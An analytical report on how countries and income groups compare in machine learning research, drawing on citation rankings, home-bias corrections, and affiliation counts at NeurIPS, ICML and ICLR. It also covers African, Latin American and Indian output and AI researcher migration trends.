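The United States led the top-100 lists for every year from 2021 to 2024, but China has more than twice the American share in ASPI's ranking. The difference in the years covered doesn't explain this, because the American lead in the top 100 was largest in 2021, which ASPI's ranking also covers. The two rankings differ in at least four other ways.

The cut-off probably matters most. In its largest year, ASPI's top decile contained nearly 190 times as many papers as a top-100 list, so it gives far more weight to volume. Poleg's count supports this explanation because it uses OpenAlex, the database behind Stanford HAI's top-100 lists, and still puts China ahead in the top decile.

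ASPI's reasons for choosing the top tenth are weaker for machine learning than for other technologies. Gaida and colleagues say the top 1 per cent would have left too few papers in some fields. But they found 526,738 machine learning papers for 2018–2022, so the top 1 per cent would have contained more than 5,000.

They also justify using highly cited papers by pointing to the papers' links to inventions, but those links are strongest at the very top. Patents refer to 80 per cent of the papers in the top 0.01 per cent by citations and to 40 per cent of those in the top 1 per cent. A ranking by the top 1 per cent would also be useful, and it might well be closer than the current one.

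The balance between journals and conferences also affects these shares, because Web of Science covers conferences incompletely. ASPI also counts only citations from within the Core Collection, which doesn't directly include preprints, so a paper cited mostly in preprints will score lower than its influence would suggest. As in the journal lists, India alone does better here than all the poorer countries together do at the leading conferences.

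Like the journal lists, a broad search brings in a lot of applied work. ASPI ranks these papers together with papers on machine learning methods, so an applied paper's chance of reaching the most-cited tenth depends partly on how often researchers in its field cite one another. Nobody outside ASPI can measure this effect without the search terms.

ASPI's own data suggest that a country's share depends heavily on the subject. In natural language processing, which ASPI tracks separately, the United States had 24.8 per cent of the top decile in 2019–2023 and China had 24.1 per cent. China did not have the lead it had in machine learning, even though ASPI used the same database, cut-off and method of dividing credit for both fields. Google was the leading institution in natural language processing over the 21 years, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences led in machine learning. In the 2021–2025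 data, China leads in natural language processing too.

The last difference is that Stanford HAI uses whole counting and ASPI uses fractional counting, but this probably explains little of the disagreement. When Ezugwu and colleagues counted only first authors instead of using whole counts, the American share fell by 28 per cent and the Chinese share by roughly a fifth. First-author counting differs from ASPI's method, but the difference between these two falls is far too small to turn the American lead in the top 100 into a Chinese lead of more than two to one.

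A top-100 list is better for finding out where the most famous work comes from, and the most-cited tenth of papers is better for comparing the size of countries' active and reasonably influential research communities.

### Home bias in citations

A large country has an advantage in any citation ranking if its researchers mostly cite each other. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured this tendency using 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading journals in 20 scientific fields. The articles received about 202 million citations. China got 57.2 per cent of its citations from Chinese papers, and the United States got 37.1 per cent from American ones.

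Some of this is only to be expected. If a country writes a fifth of the world's papers, about a fifth of the citations to its work should come from home even if its researchers have no preference for each other. Qiu and colleagues therefore subtract the country's share of the world's papers:

home bias = (home citations received / all citations received) − (country's papers / world's papers)

| Country | Home share of citations (%) | Expected home share (%) | Home bias (points) |
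|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2 | 14.9 | 42.3 |
| India | 26.8 | 3.6 | 23.2 |
| Iran | 24.8 | 1.6 | 23.2 |
| United States | 37.1 | 21.2 | 15.9 |

China has the largest home bias among the 20 countries with the most papers. It was already 28.5 points for articles from 2000 and has grown since, while other countries' home bias has stayed fairly stable. China also has the largest home bias in 18 of the 20 fields, including computer science. Distance from other countries and language differences don't explain the result.

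Qiu and colleagues then adjust the rankings by reducing each country's home citations to the expected number, which lowers its total by a percentage equal to its home bias. The United States stays first, but China's total falls from 16.9 million citations to about 9.8 million, which moves it from second place to fourth, behind the United Kingdom and Germany.

ASPI leaves out the Chinese and Russian citation indexes partly to limit citations among compatriots, and Wong Leung and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' professional networks can raise citation counts. But Qiu and colleagues found China's home bias in Web of Science, the database ASPI uses, so leaving out those indexes doesn't remove it.

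The effect of home bias on the machine learning ranking is harder to estimate. If each country's share of the top decile shrank in proportion to its home bias, China's would fall from 36.5 per cent to 21.1 and the American share from 15.4 to 13.0, leaving China with 1.6 times the American share. India would have 4.1 per cent and Iran 1.8. These figures come from all 20 fields and are only an illustration. In practice, a cut in citations would push some papers out of the top decile and leave others unaffected. A proper test would remove the surplus home citations from each paper and then recalculate the top decile.

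Some of China's home bias may also arise because researchers in the same country work on similar problems, so not all of it should be treated as inflation. Qiu and colleagues don't claim to know why the bias is so large, but they find that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations are less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic. That suggests some of the extra citations have more to do with courtesy or career interests than with the content of the work.

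Foreign researchers can also create an apparent home bias by citing a country's articles too little. Suppose an article deserves 50 citations from China and 50 from abroad. If foreign researchers cite it only 25 times, its home share rises from 50 to 67 per cent, even though Chinese researchers cite it exactly as much as it deserves. The correction would then reduce a total that was already too low. This may well happen in practice, since *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese Scientific Giants?*, by Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, found that American researchers in chemistry cite Chinese articles 28 per cent less than articles from other countries, even after allowing for quality.

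China's growth also appears in counts of papers, which home citations affect much less. Its share of articles in the leading computer science journals rose from 2.4 per cent in 2000 to 42.5 per cent in 2021. Qiu and colleagues selected those journals by their citations, so the figure depends partly on citation habits, but all of the journals are international and publish in English. China would very probably lead in machine learning even without home bias, though the bias may exaggerate its lead.

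Home bias puts smaller countries at a disadvantage. A researcher in Ghana or Bolivia has few compatriots in the field who could cite their work, while a researcher in China or the United States has tens of thousands. Correcting for home bias would help most poor countries slightly relative to the leaders, but it would lower the scores of India and Iran.

### Manipulated citations

Home bias can arise without dishonesty, but some researchers deliberately inflate citations by citing their own work excessively or trading citations with others. They have an incentive to do this where pay and promotion depend on publications. Gaida and colleagues note that Chinese researchers have received large personal bonuses for papers in top journals, though these bonuses aren't evidence of manipulation.

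ASPI's safeguards are partial. Removing a retracted paper stops it from counting towards its own country's share, but doesn't by itself remove its citations of other papers. Journals can take years to find and retract fraudulent work, so the safeguards work less well for recent papers. A top-tenth ranking is also easier to manipulate than a top-100 list, because a paper needs far fewer extra citations to get in.

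Manipulation would have to be extremely common to explain China's lead, however. In 2018–2022, China's share of the 56,602 machine learning papers in the top decile was 15.3 percentage points higher than that of the United States, a lead of about 8,600 full papers. A few citation rings could not produce a gap that large, but they could easily change the position of a country with only a few dozen papers in the top decile.

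## Author affiliations at the leading conferences

Acceptance at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR is a second measure of influence, and citation habits affect it much less because reviewers usually choose papers before many people have cited them. Researchers in high-income countries wrote about 96 per cent of NeurIPS papers in 2015 and about 70 per cent in 2025. Nearly all of the share they lost went to China, while the combined share of lower-middle-income and low-income countries stayed near one per cent.

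### What acceptance measures

*The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (Chan, Okolo and colleagues, 2021) uses conference papers as a sign of who is producing research, because conferences are the main place where the field shares its progress. *Using PARAT to Rank Companies by Top AI Conference Publications*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, does the same for companies, using papers from 13 conferences.

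The three leading conferences accept roughly a quarter of the papers they receive. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 in 2025, according to the business news site KrASIA. For 2026, ICLR reports accepting 5,357 of 19,525, and ICML 6,552 of 24,661.

A count of accepted papers gives each one the same weight, regardless of its influence. A 2015 paper on Faster R-CNN, a method for finding objects in images, had more than 56,700 citations when it won the NeurIPS Test of Time award in 2025. It counts the same as each of the other 402 NeurIPS papers from 2015, including any that nobody cited. Acceptance also depends on the judgment of a few reviewers, who can be wrong or biased.

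The count also depends on who submits. In a 2026 analysis of NeurIPS authors, The Economist points out that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of America's leading researchers work in secretive company labs. Conference counts may therefore overstate China's position in research as a whole, including unpublished work. A clear advantage of conference counts over citation counts is that a paper from last year counts as much as one from 2015.

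### The rankings of 2019 and 2020

Gleb Chuvpilo, an investor, ranked countries and institutions by their papers at NeurIPS and ICML. ActuIA's *AI Research Rankings 2019* (2019) reports the top of his first list, which covers 2,200 papers. Google had a "publication index" of 167.3, Stanford 82.3 and MIT 69.8. The decimals suggest that Chuvpilo divided the credit for joint papers. If so, Google had 7.6 per cent of the papers at the two conferences, about twice the share of any university.

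Chan and colleagues report that in the 2020 edition of Chuvpilo's ranking, the United States came first and China second, and none of the top ten countries was in Latin America, Africa or South-East Asia. They name Vietnam, in 27th place, as the highest-ranked country from those regions, but they must have left out Singapore, which is in South-East Asia and has two universities that publish heavily in the field. Eight of the top ten institutions were American. Chuvpilo also listed the top 100 universities and the top 100 companies, and none of the 200 was based in Africa or Latin America.

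### Papers by income group

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues provide a much longer series. They collected the accepted papers from the conferences' websites and from OpenReview, the platform used for much of the reviewing. They then sorted the papers by income group, splitting each paper's credit among its affiliations.

The shares below come from the paper counts in Bakhtiarifard and colleagues. They are percentages of resolved papers, those whose affiliations could be matched to a country. The last column gives the percentage of all papers left unresolved.

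| Conference | Papers | High income | Upper-middle | Lower-middle and low | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2015 | 403 | 96.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| NeurIPS 2020 | 1,996 | 90.0 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 3,055 | 81.6 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 4,035 | 73.8 | 25.5 | 0.7 | 10.2 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 5,286 | 69.5 | 29.4 | 1.0 | 19.7 |
| ICML 2017 | 434 | 94.7 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
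| ICML 2025 | 3,257 | 73.3 | 25.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| ICLR 2018 | 338 | 95.9 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| ICLR 2025 | 3,703 | 75.9 | 23.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| ICLR 2026 | 5,352 | 68.3 | 30.7 | 1.0 | 12.4 |

At all three conferences, the high-income share has fallen by 20 percentage points or more, and the upper-middle share has risen by about as much. The low-income and lower-middle groups have accounted for between 0.4 and 1.4 per cent of NeurIPS papers in every year since 2010. Their share was 3 to 4 per cent in most years before that, but China was probably still in the lower-middle group then.

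The two poorer groups had the equivalent of 3.6 papers at NeurIPS in 2015 and 43.9 in 2025. This was a twelvefold rise, but their share stayed roughly flat because the number of resolved papers grew nearly elevenfold. Almost all of the two groups' papers come from lower-middle-income countries. Low-income countries had no credit at NeurIPS from 2010 to 2016 and 2.5 papers in 2025. At ICLR 2026 they had 0.2 of a paper, which could be one of five affiliations on a single paper.

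The table above leaves out the ICLR figures for 2022 and 2023 because they look wrong. The data contain 3,804 papers for 2023 but only 2,260 for 2024, so the earlier years probably include papers that ICLR didn't accept. The totals for 2025 and 2026 are within five papers of ICLR's own.

### Has the distribution become more skewed?

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues write that low- and middle-income countries are clearly under-represented and that the distribution "has only gotten more skewed in recent years". The first claim is right, but their own data contradict the second, at least if "low- and middle-income" has its usual meaning. The combined share of low- and middle-income countries at NeurIPS rose from 3.9 per cent in 2015 to 30.5 per cent in 2025.

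Even the comparison between high-income countries and the two poorest groups doesn't support the claim. High-income countries had 107 papers for every one from the poorer groups in 2015 and 67 in 2025, but the ratio fluctuates and was about 110 in 2024, which suggests no clear trend rather than progress.

The claim does hold for the gap between developing countries, which has widened. For every paper from the poorer groups, upper-middle-income countries had about three in 2015 and 28 in 2025.

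Upper-middle-income countries have done so well because of China. The Economist counted 2,171 first authors at NeurIPS 2025 who worked in these countries, all but 19 of them in China. The others were in Iran, Turkey, Brazil, Colombia, Armenia, Malaysia and South Africa.

If the same proportion applies to Bakhtiarifard and colleagues' fractional counts, high-income countries produced about 98 per cent of the NeurIPS 2025 papers from outside China. In 2015 their share was between 96 and 99 per cent, depending on how many of that year's 12 upper-middle-income papers were Chinese. On this estimate, the balance between rich and poor countries outside China has hardly changed at NeurIPS in ten years.

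### How much the unresolved papers matter

About a fifth of NeurIPS 2025 papers could not be matched to a country, compared with almost none in 2015. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues attribute such gaps to missing, generic or ambiguous affiliations, and note that the software can also place a global organization in the wrong country.

The high-income share has fallen even if every unresolved NeurIPS 2025 paper came from a high-income country. In that case it would be 75.5 per cent, 20 points lower than in 2015. If the unresolved papers all came from upper-middle-income countries, it would be 56 per cent. At ICML 2025, where only 3.5 per cent of papers are unresolved, the share is 73 per cent.

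The unresolved papers could change the poorer groups' figure proportionally more, because it is so small. Software may well be less likely to match a little-known university in Bangladesh than Stanford. The poorer groups would need about 6 per cent of the unresolved papers, nearly six times their share of the rest, to have 2 per cent of all NeurIPS 2025 papers. That is possible, but ICML's 1.3 per cent suggests that the true figure isn't much above 1 per cent.

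### Who led at NeurIPS 2025

Which country leads a conference can depend on what the analyst counts. Suppose a conference has three papers. The first has a single author, who works in the United States. The second has a first author in the United States and a co-author in China. The third has six authors, all in China. The United States leads by two to one in first authors. China leads by seven to two in authorships, which count every author on every paper. The countries tie at two each if the analyst counts papers with at least one author in the country.

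There are at least three usable counts for NeurIPS 2025. The Economist counts first authors by the country where they work, according to MUFG, which reprints its top ten. Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, counts authorships in its *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* counts individual researchers, based on a sample of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors.

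| Source | What it counts | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | First authors | 2,152 | 1,810 | 1.19 |
| Carnegie Endowment | Researchers, by workplace | 41% | 34% | 1.21 |
| Paper Copilot | Authorships | 12,046 | 9,058 | 1.33 |

China leads in all three, though its lead in authorships is noticeably larger, perhaps because its papers have more authors on average. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) also found that China had become the largest contributor, in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*. They work for AI World, a project that maps AI research. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's method, which counts each affiliation once per paper, so a large team at one university doesn't raise the total.

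The United States could still lead in papers with at least one author in the country. China has 342 more papers when counted by first author, but the United States would overtake it on the broader count if American researchers co-wrote enough papers led from elsewhere. This is possible because about 1,800 papers had first authors outside both countries. Papers written jointly by researchers in the two countries count once for each, which also narrows the gap in relative terms.

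Hong Kong doesn't appear in The Economist's list of countries, so its researchers are almost certainly counted under China, which has 37 per cent of the first authors. The World Bank treats Hong Kong as a separate, high-income economy. That may be one reason why the whole upper-middle-income group, which includes China, has only 29 per cent of papers in the data from Bakhtiarifard and colleagues.

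China's lead at NeurIPS is very recent. In 2022, 46 per cent of NeurIPS authors worked in the United States and 27 per cent in China, according to the Carnegie Endowment, although the sample was much smaller that year. The Economist found that 2025 was the first year in which more NeurIPS papers had lead authors in China than in either the United States or Europe. At ICML, held a few months earlier, the United States was still slightly ahead, with 5,920 authorships to China's 5,521, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*.

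### ICLR 2026 and the papers chosen for talks

China was further ahead at ICLR in April 2026, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists 11,395 Chinese authorships and 5,251 American ones, a ratio of more than two to one. The eight leading countries total only about 20,000 authorships, compared with 26,000 at NeurIPS 2025, although the two conferences accepted almost the same number of papers. The data therefore probably lacks a country for many ICLR authors, and the true ratio could be much lower if Americans are overrepresented among them.

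Two other counts give China a smaller lead. *Basically a Chinese racket*, Ling's report in the South China Morning Post, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy. Mainland Chinese institutions had about 44 per cent of the papers from the 50 most prolific institutions, and American ones had about 32 per cent. These percentages leave out every institution below the top 50, so some social media users were wrong to add Hong Kong's 7.7 per cent and conclude that China had written more than half of the conference's papers.

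The other count separates posters from oral presentations. Most accepted papers get only a poster, and ICLR chose about 4 per cent for an oral. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) found that Chinese institutions had about 40 per cent of the affiliations on posters and 30 per cent of those on orals, while American institutions had about 30 per cent and 40 per cent. AI World says this is consistent with its findings for NeurIPS 2025.

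The same pattern appears in the citation rankings, where the United States led among the 100 most-cited papers and China led among the most-cited tenth. Because the two measures are so different, their agreement makes it less likely that citation habits alone explain the American lead at the top. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the American lead at ICLR 2026 is only about 20 papers out of 223 orals, and the people who choose orals may favor well-known institutions.

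### Leading institutions

Tsinghua University in Beijing is first in Paper Copilot's count for NeurIPS 2025, with 859 authorships. Peking University has 607, Google 550 and Shanghai Jiao Tong University 517. The next four are the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the University of Science and Technology of China, Zhejiang University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Google is the only American institution in the top eight, while Chuvpilo's top ten five years earlier included eight American institutions. The two lists use different methods, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

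The order at the top depends on the method. KrASIA reports that AI World ranks Tsinghua first, Google second and Peking third. The Carnegie Endowment ranks Peking first, whereas Google led its ranking for 2022. In *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, Stan (2026) names Peking and Tsinghua as the top two. At ICML 2025, Google had 543 authorships and Tsinghua had 473.

Tsinghua had 332 papers at ICLR 2026, about 6 per cent of the conference, while Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT each had roughly half as many, according to Ling. All the low-income and lower-middle-income countries together had the equivalent of 45 papers. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Tsinghua seems to get full credit for joint papers, but that difference in counting is far too small to explain the gap.

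A few Southern institutions outside China have also risen. Between 2022 and 2025, the National University of Singapore moved from 25th to 13th place in the Carnegie Endowment's ranking, and Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore, moved from 29th to 16th. Praas and colleagues single out the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which opened in 2019. Singapore and Abu Dhabi are both rich, and no Indian institution made the Carnegie Endowment's top 30 in 2022 or 2025.

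### The rest of the Global South

The Economist's list is especially useful for studying small countries, because it includes every country with at least one first author at NeurIPS 2025. It covers 5,763 first authors, more than the 5,286 papers that Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found, probably because it includes papers outside the main track.

| Definition of the Global South | First authors | Share (%) |
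|---|---|---|
| UN developing economies | 2,407 | 41.8 |
| Without China | 255 | 4.4 |
| Without China, Singapore, the UAE and Saudi Arabia | 60 | 1.0 |

Of the last 60, India has 28, Vietnam eight, Iran six and Turkey four. Brazil, Chile and Colombia have three each, for a Latin American total of nine. Africa has two, one in Kenya and one in South Africa. Armenia, Malaysia and Pakistan have one each.

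Vietnam is joint 26th on this list, almost the same position Chuvpilo gave it in 2020. India is joint 15th with the United Arab Emirates, which has less than 1 per cent of India's population. India comes much higher, at third, in ASPI's machine learning ranking, which includes a lot of applied work from journals.

First-author counts understate the contribution of countries whose researchers mostly join projects led from elsewhere. For example, they leave out an African co-author on an American-led paper. But the fractional counts, which include co-authors, also put the poorer countries at about one per cent, so the counting method doesn't explain why the figure is so low.

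Both kinds of count assign authors to the country where they work, and many researchers from developing countries work abroad. In the Carnegie Endowment's data, 57 per cent of NeurIPS 2025 authors took their first degree in China, 16 percentage points more than the share who work there. According to The Economist, about 35 per cent of authors at American institutions have a first degree from China, the same share as have one from the United States. The Carnegie Endowment found that 69 per cent of authors with Chinese first degrees now work in China, up from 57 per cent in 2022.

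## Publication and career records of developing regions

Most developing regions have so few papers at the leading conferences that it is easier to compare them by counts of all AI papers. Of the 2024 papers with a known location, about 13 per cent came from South Asia, 2 per cent from Latin America and just over 1 per cent from Sub-Saharan Africa. Most African articles on machine learning have authors in more than one country, and the first author of these joint articles usually works outside Africa. Career records show that far fewer AI researchers are moving to the United States than in 2022, but they cover India and China much better than Africa or Latin America.

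### Regional shares of AI papers

Stanford HAI sorts AI papers from 2024 by World Bank region, but 37 per cent of them have no known location. The last column of the table gives each region's share of the papers with a known location.

| Region | Share of all papers (%) | Share of papers with a known location (%) |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia and Pacific | 26.42 | 42.2 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 13.52 | 21.6 |
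| South Asia | 8.25 | 13.2 |
| North America | 8.18 | 13.1 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 4.27 | 6.8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.21 | 1.9 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| Unknown | 37.33 | – |

Strictly speaking, these are shares of whole-counted credits, not of papers.

The last column may understate the poorer regions' shares, because missing locations are probably more common there. But to reach 5 per cent of the total, Sub-Saharan Africa would need 11 per cent of the unlocated papers, more than eight times its share of the located ones, which seems very unlikely. The region has about 15 per cent of the world's people, so its share of AI papers is small for its population under any reasonable assumption about the missing locations.

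Output is also very uneven within regions. India accounts for more than nine tenths of South Asia's papers, and China for about two thirds of those from East Asia and the Pacific. Four of the five African countries that publish the most on machine learning, Egypt, Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, belong to the Middle East and North Africa region, along with Israel and the Gulf states. Africa's total is therefore well above the Sub-Saharan figure.

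An older estimate, from Draux's analysis for the data company Digital Science, is lower. *Research on artificial intelligence* puts the combined share of Africa, South America and most Asian countries at under 5 per cent of AI papers in roughly the decade to 2023, using a broad definition of AI that includes bioinformatics and cognitive psychology. However, the totals behind this estimate are inconsistent. Draux gives the United States 772,000 papers over at most 12 years, an average of at least 64,000 a year. But in the same article's yearly figures, the United States starts out behind the European Union, which had a little over 30,000 papers a year, and ends up behind China, which had nearly 60,000 in 2023. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the 5 per cent is best treated as a rough indication.

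### Machine learning in Africa

*Machine Learning Research Trends in Africa* (Ezugwu, Oyelade and colleagues, 2023) provides the longest record of African work. Its search of a Web of Science journal index found 2,468 machine learning articles from 1993 to 2021 with an author in any of the continent's 54 countries. Nearly all are recent. There were 14 in 2010, 98 in 2017 and 1,035 in 2021, which is 42 per cent of the total.

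Egypt contributed to 777 articles (31 per cent) and South Africa to 562 (23 per cent). Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia contributed to a little over 200 each, and Nigeria to 143. Ten countries, including Angola, Eritrea and South Sudan, contributed to none, and another seven to one each. Like the journal lists of highly cited work, the search misses most conference papers, so it probably undercounts research on methods more than applied research.

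About 74 per cent of the articles have authors in more than one country. At most about one article in ten has authors in two or more African countries, since the national counts add up to 2,704, only 236 more than the number of articles. At least 64 per cent must therefore have a co-author outside the continent. The United States is the most frequent partner, with 431 joint articles, followed by Saudi Arabia (338), the United Kingdom (295), China (252) and France (211).

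Research on machine learning for health is even more concentrated in North Africa. Scopus lists 3,772 publications in this area from 1993 to 2022 with contributions from African researchers, and 2,434 of them (64.5 per cent) had authors in North Africa. At most 48 of those 2,434 publications (2 per cent) also had an author in Sub-Saharan Africa. Researchers on each side of the Sahara mostly work with partners on other continents.

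Large international projects can distort the counts for small countries. One article in the African record, on the risks of surgery for patients with COVID-19, has 4,819 authors in 71 countries, nine of them African. Whole counting credits each of the nine with a full article, including Gabon, which has only four articles in all.

### Who leads the joint papers

Authorship order gives some idea of who ran a project. Besides the first author, papers have a corresponding author, who answers questions about the work and is often the senior researcher.

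Added together, the national figures from Ezugwu and colleagues put the share of articles with an African first author at about 51 per cent and the share with an African corresponding author at about 58 per cent. Both are upper limits, because the totals count an author with posts in two African countries twice, and do the same for an article with corresponding authors in two African countries.

These totals include 649 articles that were each written entirely within one African country and so have African first authors. Among the international articles, an African researcher was first author on only about a third and corresponding author on about 43 per cent.

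The balance varies a great deal between countries. The percentages below are approximate, as most of them come from rounded figures.

| Country | Articles | With authors in other countries (%) | With a first author in the country (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 777 | 76 | 44 |
| South Africa | 562 | 68 | 48 |
| Morocco | 215 | 54 | 71 |
| Algeria | 209 | 70 | 77 |
| Tunisia | 202 | 68 | 62 |
| Nigeria | 143 | 88 | 36 |
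| Ethiopia | 86 | 91 | 27 |
| Kenya | 78 | 96 | 27 |
| Tanzania | 44 | 100 | 16 |

Researchers in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia publish far less than those in Egypt or South Africa but lead most of the articles they publish. Researchers in East Africa mostly join projects that others lead. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has 11 articles, none with a first or corresponding author from the country.

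American researchers much more often lead the papers they work on. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on bias in AI, found that they contributed to 389 papers and were first authors on 337, or 87 per cent. The comparison is rough, since many of those papers probably had no foreign authors. The study also found that Africa, South Asia and Latin America were substantially underrepresented among first authors and among authors overall. This matters particularly in research on bias, because researchers who don't know a society well can easily miss ways in which an AI system treats some of its people unfairly.

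African articles seem to gain few citations from having foreign co-authors. Articles with authors from more than one country averaged 12 citations by the end of 2021, compared with 10 for those from a single country. The second most-cited article in the record, a survey of methods for explaining the decisions of AI systems, had 675 citations, and both its authors worked at the same Moroccan university.

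Egypt's many joint articles with Saudi Arabia should be read with some caution. King Saud University, Taif University and Prince Sattam Bin Abdulaziz University are among the five institutions outside Africa with the most joint articles in the record. All three are in the study group of *Using Bibliometrics to Detect Unconventional Authorship Practices* (2024), which examines universities whose researchers are becoming first authors much less often. Between 2019 and 2023, the share of articles with a first author from the university fell from 48 to 29 per cent at King Saud, from 55 to 24 at Taif and from 50 to 28 at Prince Sattam, but only from 52 to 48 at Princeton, which is in the control group. At Future University in Egypt, the share fell from 44 per cent to 10, the lowest of 1,000 universities.

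These figures cover all fields of research. Honest collaboration could explain part of the decline, but so could deals in which researchers add a university's name to work done elsewhere. A country's article count can therefore grow faster than its research.

### Latin America and South-East Asia

Brazil publishes far more machine learning papers than any other country in Latin America, and much of its research is domestic. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) covers all 1,066 papers that Brazil's national AI conference accepted from 2015 to 2025. Only 13 per cent have a co-author in another country. The ten universities with the most papers are all Brazilian and public, led by the University of São Paulo with 190.

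That is far below Africa's 74 per cent, though a national conference is bound to attract more local work than international journals do. Still, it suggests that Brazil has enough researchers to sustain its own field, which very few African countries have. The field is also spreading within Brazil. The Northeast, the country's poorest region, went from 19 papers in 2015 to 65 in 2025, growing faster than the conference as a whole.

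Few people cite these papers, which average 6.5 citations each on Google Scholar. The top 1 per cent, about ten papers, have 27 per cent of all the citations, and the rest average just under five each. The subject matter may be one reason. "Portuguese language" is among the most common keywords, and Almeida and colleagues think larger international conferences would be unlikely to accept such research. A good method for processing Brazilian Portuguese could be very useful to Brazilians without being highly cited.

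Other Latin American countries are at very different stages of AI development. The *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025* (2025), from the United Nations economic commission for the region (CEPAL), scores them on infrastructure, skills and policy. Only Chile, Brazil and Uruguay score more than 60 out of 100, and eight countries, including Colombia and Ecuador, score between 35 and 60. The index doesn't measure publications, but countries with low scores probably have little of what researchers need.

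South-East Asia is harder to assess, because Stanford HAI's regional figures combine it with China, Japan and Australia. Singapore is clearly an exception, with about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, almost as many as Switzerland, which ranks first in the world. Apart from Singapore, only Vietnam and Malaysia in the region had any first authors at NeurIPS 2025.

### India's volume and citations

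Draux counts more than 17,000 Indian AI papers in 2023, up from fewer than 4,000 a decade earlier. By 2024 India had a larger share of the world's AI papers than the United States, 7.55 per cent to 7.29, according to Stanford HAI.

India lags much further behind the United States when the comparison is limited to the very top papers. In ASPI's figures for machine learning, an Indian paper was about 17 per cent less likely than an American one to reach the most-cited tenth. Relative to output, American papers were about 12 times as likely as Indian ones to be among the top 100 AI papers of 2024. India had only four papers in that group, too few for an exact ratio, and the two comparisons use different databases, but the difference between them is too large for chance alone to explain.

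India therefore produces a great deal of reasonably well-cited research but very little of the most famous work. A shortage of people with doctorates may be one reason. In Stanford HAI's data, 18.5 per cent of AI authors and inventors in India have doctorates, compared with 42 per cent in the United States. Brazil's figure is about the same as India's. Migration may be another reason, because an influential paper by an Indian researcher at Stanford counts as American.

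### How analysts trace careers

Most authors in these records publish for only a short time. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) covers two decades of research on African languages, the field in which volunteer groups such as Masakhane work. Of the 4,901 authors in its dataset, only 66 wrote ten or more of the papers. At Brazil's national conference, 80.5 per cent of authors took part in only one year and 1.9 per cent in five or more. Almeida and colleagues attribute this to students, who publish while they are studying and then move on. Some go abroad and others leave research, but publication records don't show how many do each.

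The think tank MacroPolo built a tracker of AI talent by looking up where researchers who had published at NeurIPS earned their degrees and where they now worked. It treated the country of a researcher's first degree as their country of origin. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites MacroPolo's estimate that 42 per cent of top-tier AI talent moves abroad as evidence of brain drain from developing countries. But that figure also includes people who move between rich countries, such as a German who takes a job in Switzerland, so it doesn't measure losses from the Global South.

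The Carnegie Endowment's figures for NeurIPS 2025 come from the same kind of tracing and are the most useful successor to MacroPolo's. They imply that about 18 per cent of authors at the conference took their first degree in China but count towards another country in a ranking by affiliation. This group is roughly half the size of the group of authors who work in the United States.

This method works less well for countries whose best students leave early. Someone who moves from Accra to London at 18 and takes a first degree there counts as British. The data will therefore understate brain drain from Ghana, perhaps badly.

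According to Stanford HAI, which uses its data, the data company Zeki tracks the careers of people who have contributed to AI research, datasets or models, drawing on public sources to record which country each person was in each year. A researcher who takes a job in another country counts as a departure from one and an arrival in the other. Zeki's migration figures don't depend on where anyone was born or studied, so an Indian who returns from California and an American who moves to Bangalore both count as arrivals in India.

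Zeki's data cover 21 countries. None is in Africa, Brazil is the only one in Latin America, and the data exclude China. Coverage also seems uneven among the 21, since Zeki finds more AI researchers in Singapore than in Japan, which has about 20 times as many people. One likely reason is that Japanese researchers are less visible on the websites Zeki uses.

### The fall in migration to the United States

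The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The report's chart, however, shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), which can fall much faster than arrivals. For example, if arrivals fall from 500 to 450 while departures rise from 400 to 440, net flow falls by 90 per cent, from 100 to ten, but arrivals fall by only 10 per cent. If the headline figures describe net flow, as the chart suggests, arrivals could have fallen by much less than 89 per cent.

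Measuring from 2017 also hides a rise in between. American net flow peaked at a monthly average of 324.6 people in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. The United States therefore gained about 3,900 people in 2022 and 312 in 2025, a very small gain for a country with about 220,000 people in the data. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* reports that Zeki's own analysis for 2025 put the country at the break-even point.

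Part of the latest drop may be due to delays in the data. People are often slow to update their online profiles after a move, and Zeki assumes that they are still in their last known country until they do. Recent arrivals and departures will therefore both look too low, which is consistent with Stanford HAI's finding that both have been declining. Later updates could raise the figures for 2025 but are unlikely to reverse the trend. If the 80 per cent also refers to net flow, the United States was gaining about 130 people a month in 2024, already 60 per cent below the peak.

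### India's losses and recovery

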